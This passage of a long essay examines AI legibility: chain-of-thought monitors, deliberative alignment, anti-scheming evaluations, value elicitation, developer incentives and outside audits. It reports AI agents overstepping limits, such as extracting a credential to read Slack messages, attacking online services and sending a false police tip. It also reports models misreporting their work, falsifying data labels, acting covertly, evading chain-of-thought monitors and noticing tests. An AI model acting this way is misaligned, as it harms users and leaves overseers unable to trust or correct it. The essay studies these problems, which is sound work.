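A developer could run both kinds of monitor, one on the actions and one on the full record, and investigate whatever either flags. On AISI's records this combination would have missed no more than 19% of violations, but it would also have raised more false alarms. The 19% depends on which violations the simulation produced. In a case study published on 23 November, AISI warned that the choice of attack policy, the strategy the attacking model follows, can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

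### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

People have the same difficulty as AI monitors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Some saw only the model's answer, while others also saw an explanation. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

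In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra words didn't make the answers more accurate.

These experiments used questions with known answers. For moral questions, giving reasons may make even less difference. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave people advice on a moral dilemma. Participants followed the advice about as readily without an argument as with one. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, so the effect isn't specific to chatbots. The researchers suggest that people welcome advice as an easy way out of a dilemma. If that's right, a reviewer who has to approve hundreds of an AI's hard decisions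 may give its reasons little weight.

Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's mistake quick to spot, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer. They weighed the effort of checking against its benefit. A loan officer can quickly check a debt ratio against a payslip, but has no similar way to check "on balance, this applicant seems unlikely to cope", which is closer to how people write about values.

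Training can widen this gap. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The models got better at convincing people they were right, but not at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long passages and 18.3% for programming problems. Models' accounts of their own work can also be incomplete. According to system card excerpts reproduced by Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

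These results are a reason to give reviewers more than an explanation. A bank could ask its staff to judge the application before they see the model's reasons, and have the model cite documents they can look up. But neither step would determine what the bank should value.

### Writing the values down

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out a chain of command in which a developer's instructions generally override a user's and OpenAI's most basic rules override both. It also includes many examples of good and bad responses. A 2025 revision added that an agent should act only within a scope of autonomy agreed with the people it works for. By that standard, AISI's simulations are fairly easy to judge, at least where the instructions were explicit.

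A company can also use a written standard to reject its own model. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and accurately reporting what it had done.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgment. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to build biological weapons. Otherwise Anthropic mostly explains what it wants and why, and hopes that Claude will work out what to do in situations nobody foresaw. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical aims, in case training has given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. It also wants Claude's reasoning to reflect the true reasons for its behaviour.

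Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable than this approach, and that people can more easily tell when a model has broken one. An auditor can check the rule "ignore religion" with paired applications, as in the loan experiment. The instruction "treat applicants as a wise and fair lender would" covers many more cases, including ones where a rule would give a foolish result, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether a decision satisfied it.

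Even detailed rules leave room for disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness and profit, and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' responses differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers also had three AI models judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges' agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Everyday requests would produce much more agreement than these deliberately hard cases, but hard cases are where someone would most want to look up the answer.

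Some standards depend on how people would react. OpenAI's monitor grades Astra's misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where grade 3 is for actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In a simulation of 54,218 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI counted 34 flags at that level for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Most people would object to that, but reasonable users could easily disagree about whether to object to an agent that merges code without asking first.

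### Training a model to reason from the rules

A developer can keep its rules in a document for auditors, or train the model to think about them before it answers. OpenAI does the second, in a method called deliberative alignment. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Deliberative Alignment*:

1. The researchers give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant written policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then answers.
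2. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the researchers keep only the good ones.
3. They remove the policy from the prompts and train a model to reproduce the reasoning and the answers. It learns to recall the rules and apply them without seeing them.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply with the policy. At this stage the grader can't see the chain of thought, because the researchers didn't want to teach the model to write deceptive reasoning.

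Models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. Ordinary training on examples usually doesn't achieve both, because a model that becomes stricter tends to refuse more of everything. The reasoning is also easier to audit in one respect, because a reader can compare the rule the model cites with the rule OpenAI wrote.

But the third step trains the chain of thought directly. The model learns to write text that cites good rules, and this makes such text weaker evidence about its motives. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that one model in ten has bad motives. Before training, 60% of the chains written by well-motivated models cite the relevant rule, compared with 20% of the chains written by badly motivated ones. An auditor who reads a chain that cites the rule can lower the chance of bad motives from 10% to

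(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 3.6%.

After training, the two rates are 95% and 90%. The same calculation now gives 9.5%, so the auditor learns almost nothing from reading the chain.

The training may still have been worthwhile. If it also reduced the share of badly motivated models from 10% to 2%, a model whose chain cited the rule would have a 1.9% chance of bad motives, down from 3.6% before the training. Nearly all of that improvement would come from the training rather than from reading the chain, so the developer would need some other way to find out whether the share had fallen.

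OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into this difficulty when they applied the method to scheming. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 principles that included not acting covertly and being open with people about its reasoning. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test of alignment, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. They couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models getting better at noticing tests.

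Apollo's tests of Astra a year later were similarly inconclusive. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. This could mean that Astra responds to moral reasons, but it also voiced awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, and Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence either way.

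Training on written rules can also affect legibility. AISI thinks some unclear phrases in Astra's reasoning would make sense to a reader with the right context, such as the classification levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity policy. A reader without the policy might find these passages harder to follow than reasons in the model's own words.

OpenAI believes it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chains of thought. That is compatible with teaching a model to reason from policies by example, but an outsider would want to know exactly what the company counts as significant direct pressure. Another way to ease the tension is to look for evidence of motive outside the chain of thought. OpenAI mentions activation readings and "confessions" as options. A confession is a separate report that the model writes after its answer. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing the model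 admits in it lowers the reward for the answer.

### Marking the reasoning as well as the verdict

Most tests of AI ethics check whether a model reaches the approved verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) also scores the model's reasoning. It has 1,000 moral scenarios in which an AI either advises a person or acts alone. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid. It should include, for example, identifying who would be affected, weighing the considerations against each other and recommending something the person can do.

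In a simplified example of the scoring, a loan model must decide whether to lend to a man who fell behind on his payments while caring for his sick mother. The rubric gives 3 points for considering whether another loan would leave him worse off, 2 for weighing his past record against his recent one, and 1 for a clear recommendation. One response approves a smaller loan, does all three, and scores 6 out of 6. Another approves the same loan because "family comes first" and scores 1. A test that scored only the verdict would rate them equally.

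Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did on *MoReBench*. This should concern longtermists, because it suggests that developers can't count on moral reasoning to improve as models' other abilities do. In a second set of 150 examples, models had to reason within five ethical theories. They favoured some theories, particularly Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce, and Kant's ethics of duty.

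A high score shows that a model can write good moral reasoning, but not that the reasoning produced its verdict. The paragraph about debt in the loan experiment might have scored quite well on a rubric that didn't mention religion. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, call this the facsimile problem, since a model may imitate moral reasoning without responding to the considerations it describes. A partial remedy is to test whether the verdict changes when a morally relevant fact is changed, and stays the same when an irrelevant one is. This is the loan experiment's method, with human values used to decide which facts should matter.

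Another problem is that developers could train models to satisfy the criteria once they are published. Scores would then rise because of the training, as citations of the rules did in deliberative alignment.

### Whose values count?

Every standard so far comes from a small group. OpenAI and Anthropic staff wrote the companies' documents, and *MoReBench* reflects the views of the experts who wrote its criteria. To get wider input, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't, but the company still decided which disagreements to act on.

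Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a more systematic process in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Two of their six criteria for a good "alignment target" (whatever a developer trains a model towards) are that it is legible, so people can read and understand the values in it, and that people can audit how it was produced. Ordinary training on people's preferences between answers does badly on both because it turns thousands of choices into the weights of a reward model. Nobody can look up which values those weights contain or who contributed them.

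In their alternative, a language model interviews someone about what an AI should consider in a particular situation, and keeps asking until the person gets past slogans and describes what they pay attention to when they choose well. The model then writes this down as a short "values card", which the person can correct. Other participants read stories about someone who moved from acting on one card to acting on another, and vote on whether that person became wiser. The votes connect the cards in a "moral graph", in which the values that most people consider wiser for a situation rank highest.

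The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including what an AI should tell a Christian girl considering an abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair even if their own value didn't rank first. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, even though no one had designated those people as experts in advance.

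These results are encouraging for such a divisive subject, but they only show that people liked the process. They don't show that a model trained on the graph would behave better, because the researchers left the training for later work. The process also uses a language model to conduct the interviews and word the cards. If the model nudged people towards its own way of putting things, their approval of the cards might not reveal this, since people often accept well-written text without much checking. An auditor could compare the cards with the interview transcripts, or repeat the interviews with a different model.

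A vote on which values are wiser also assumes that people broadly agree on what it means to grow wiser. Someone who thinks abortion is always wrong may see a story about becoming more open-minded as a story of decline, and the graph would record her as outvoted. That may be tolerable for a chatbot's advice, but longtermists worry about systems whose values could last for centuries, which raises the stakes for whoever loses the vote. The people with the most at stake haven't been born, so they can't be interviewed. A moral graph could include them only through later revisions, so its developers would have to keep the target open to change after a powerful system had begun to act on it.

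## Will developers and funders pay for legibility?

Later generations could revise a powerful system's values only if somebody had kept the means to inspect it. Developers make most of the decisions that preserve or destroy those means. A readable system may need to reason for longer than an opaque one and may be less capable. The developer bears these disadvantages, but much of the benefit goes to other people, including people who haven't been born.

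### Why a developer might choose the opaque model

Some of the costs are already known. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Classifiers read a model's activations at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

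A developer may also have to give up a cheaper design. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a model with 100 layers, run twice before each token, might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model. The smaller model would need less memory and so cost less to deploy, but more of its reasoning could happen without text.

Some invented numbers show why a company might accept that trade. Suppose an opaque design saves it $200 million and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected cost to the world is

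0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

But the company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, so it gains by choosing the opaque design. If the disaster were extinction, the gap between the company's loss and society's would be far wider, because the company's loss would still be at most $100 billion.

Competition adds to the pressure. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it was scrambling to gain ground on Anthropic among business customers, according to Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. Imagine two companies that each choose a readable or an opaque design. This table gives one company's profit in billions of dollars, again with invented numbers:

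| | Rival stays readable | Rival goes opaque |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company stays readable | 10 | 6 |
| Company goes opaque | 13 | 8 |

The company earns more by going opaque whatever its rival does. If the rival faces the same choice, both go opaque and each earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had stayed readable. An agreement could solve this if each company could check that the other was complying.

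Developers themselves benefit from legibility. OpenAI's researchers used their agents' written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the outside investigation, wrote that it would have been much harder without those transcripts. Developers will therefore probably pay for enough legibility to investigate their own accidents. Longtermists want more legibility than that, because they also worry about accidents that nobody would survive to investigate.

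### What the industry recommended and what OpenAI did

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives much the same advice as Korbak and colleagues. Its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results where appropriate, and use them in decisions about algorithms, data and architecture. A developer might, for example, reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

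The brief also recommends that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", and that they prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning until interpretability offers similar insight. Both recommendations apply only "all else equal", so other considerations may override them. Like Korbak and colleagues, the brief doesn't recommend publishing the chains of thought.

OpenAI has done well at measuring and publishing. It evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and it has released most of its tests. It began reporting controllability with GPT-5.4 Thinking. That model controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI has also published results that got worse, reporting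 a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in its system card for Astra.

Decisions that the results changed are harder to find. OpenAI released Astra despite the decrease, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. It did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it cited deception and the model's tendency to exceed its authority. OpenAI can fairly reply that Astra broke fewer restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that monitors could also read its actions. The Forum's wording allows that judgment. But OpenAI hasn't said how large a loss of monitorability it would refuse to accept, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad score would ever stop a release.

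Publishing test results can also put off customers. Potential customers learned from news reports on Astra's launch that the model was harder to monitor. A company that had never run the tests would have had no such result to report. An industry-wide requirement to run the tests and publish the results would remove this disadvantage. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. It could set such a requirement, though companies that write their own standards have a reason to make them easy to meet.

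### Could safety cases change the incentive?

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed making a safety case for training new models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Mowshowitz doubts the proposal would be enough, but thinks developers who fully implemented it would be far ahead of current practice. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, and it said its new requirements were slowing model releases.

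This could make opacity expensive for the developer. If a company had to show that it could detect a model's plans for sabotage before continuing to train the model, every loss of monitorability might cause a delay. How well this works depends on who judges the company's argument. OpenAI says its own Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both belong to the organisation that would bear the cost of a delay.

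David Robinson, who led the writing of Astra's system card and resigned from OpenAI in the autumn, doubts that resources are the main obstacle. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls alignment a science problem that "we don't know how" to solve. But he also describes a gap that money could help to fill. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague in his three and a half years at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

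### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on keeping written reasoning readable before they joined the company, and Wang was a co-author. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, describes the dispute in detail.

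That summer Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason for longer without writing down their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then shared a version without company secrets with him.

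On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak and asked the three researchers to unlock their phones. Its security officers saw that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later the company fired all three.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, in the Financial Express, reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders say that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described publicly and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal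 but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

The researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. According to Understanding AI, they also say it gave each of them a different reason:

- Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, so talking to METR was his job.
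- Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property.
- Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she had asked it to remove the access. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

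OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and the disappearing messages may have contained evidence that could have helped either side. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about secrets and also annoy the company by raising safety concerns. Whatever the reason, the firings may discourage others. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups, while OpenAI says it encourages internal debate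 and forgives mistakes made in good faith.

The researchers and OpenAI partly agree. In an open letter of 8 October, the researchers wrote that companies that rely on monitorability for safety shouldn't do anything that reduces it further. OpenAI replied that preserving monitorability requires "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". But it didn't promise in that statement to stop reducing monitorability in the meantime. If every company waits for the others, they could all end up with opaque models they didn't want.

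### What outsiders may see

Companies that agreed to keep their models readable would need someone to check that they did. Outside groups have had only limited access so far. METR's team spent six days working in OpenAI's offices on the Hugging Face investigation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

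OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models on full chains of thought. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep this text from competitors, who could train their own models on it. AISI could avoid that risk by running an open model on its own computers, but such a model might be worse at spotting violations.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces Apollo's terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

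1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The first claim matters because outsiders have had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chains of thought. Rewards can accidentally shape a model's reasoning, so a sincere assurance could still be wrong. Apollo will have access to relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training.

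OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't do so solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm a finding and how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

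Anthropic has agreed to give METR "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools, but tells employees not to share model architectures, which it considers too likely to leak. An outsider would need some of that information to check whether a company had moved its models' reasoning out of text. A company could instead reveal much less than the full design by letting an auditor confirm an upper limit on opaque serial depth, the number of steps a model can take between readable tokens. Pachocki has already made a rough claim of this kind, writing that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

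### Accountability and the law

Access also matters after something has gone wrong. *Suspicious Minds*, by Winter and Cullen O'Keefe (2026), argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. The article opens with the incidents of 2026. Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Google's Gemini hacked several companies, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

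The false tip shows what would be lost without legible decisions. Computer records can establish that an agent sent it, but they may not show whether the agent thought the police department was real, or whether it was following a pattern that its developer should have noticed in training. The answers affect who is at fault and what the developer has to fix.

One reply is that the law could make developers pay for any damage their agents do, regardless of the agents' reasoning. Victims would then get compensation without anyone reading a chain of thought, and developers would have a financial reason to inspect their models. But a company can pay only as much as it owns, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so for the worst cases people have to be able to find the problem before it causes harm.

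Current law mostly requires documents and explanations. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in many high-risk decisions, including credit decisions. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's voluntary code of practice lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of a safety measure.

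California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report certain serious incidents, which can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight.

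None of these laws sets a minimum level of monitorability, requires developers to keep their models reasoning in words, or gives outside researchers a general right to read full chains of thought. A right to an explanation also doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

### Who pays for the research?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that the US government should fund interpretability and make it a strategic priority, a status meant for risky research that companies may neglect because it offers no immediate commercial return. It also recommends that federal agencies work with companies and interpretability groups to find and fix weaknesses in AI used for national security.

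The memo's third proposal is that agencies should prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI, and count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. Suppose an agency could buy an opaque system for $10 million or an interpretable one for $11 million. If it valued the risk of not understanding the opaque system at $2 million, it would buy the interpretable one. This policy would reward the developers who build interpretable systems. But someone would have to justify the $2 million figure, and according to the memo, ranking companies' interpretability efforts is still difficult. The memo's case rests on national security and American leadership, so a government could accept it without giving any special weight to the distant future.

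Private funding is already substantial. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, announced plans to spend about $40 million on technical safety projects in 21 areas, only some of which concerned legibility. A year later Goodfire alone raised $150 million from investors. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a company can spend investors' money on sales and products as well as research. Still, they suggest that interpretability as a whole isn't neglected.

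Longtermist donors would probably add more by funding work with few paying customers, such as tests for concealed aims or independent checks on what companies publish about monitorability. They could also pay for a team like Apollo's to stay longer than four months, if OpenAI agreed.
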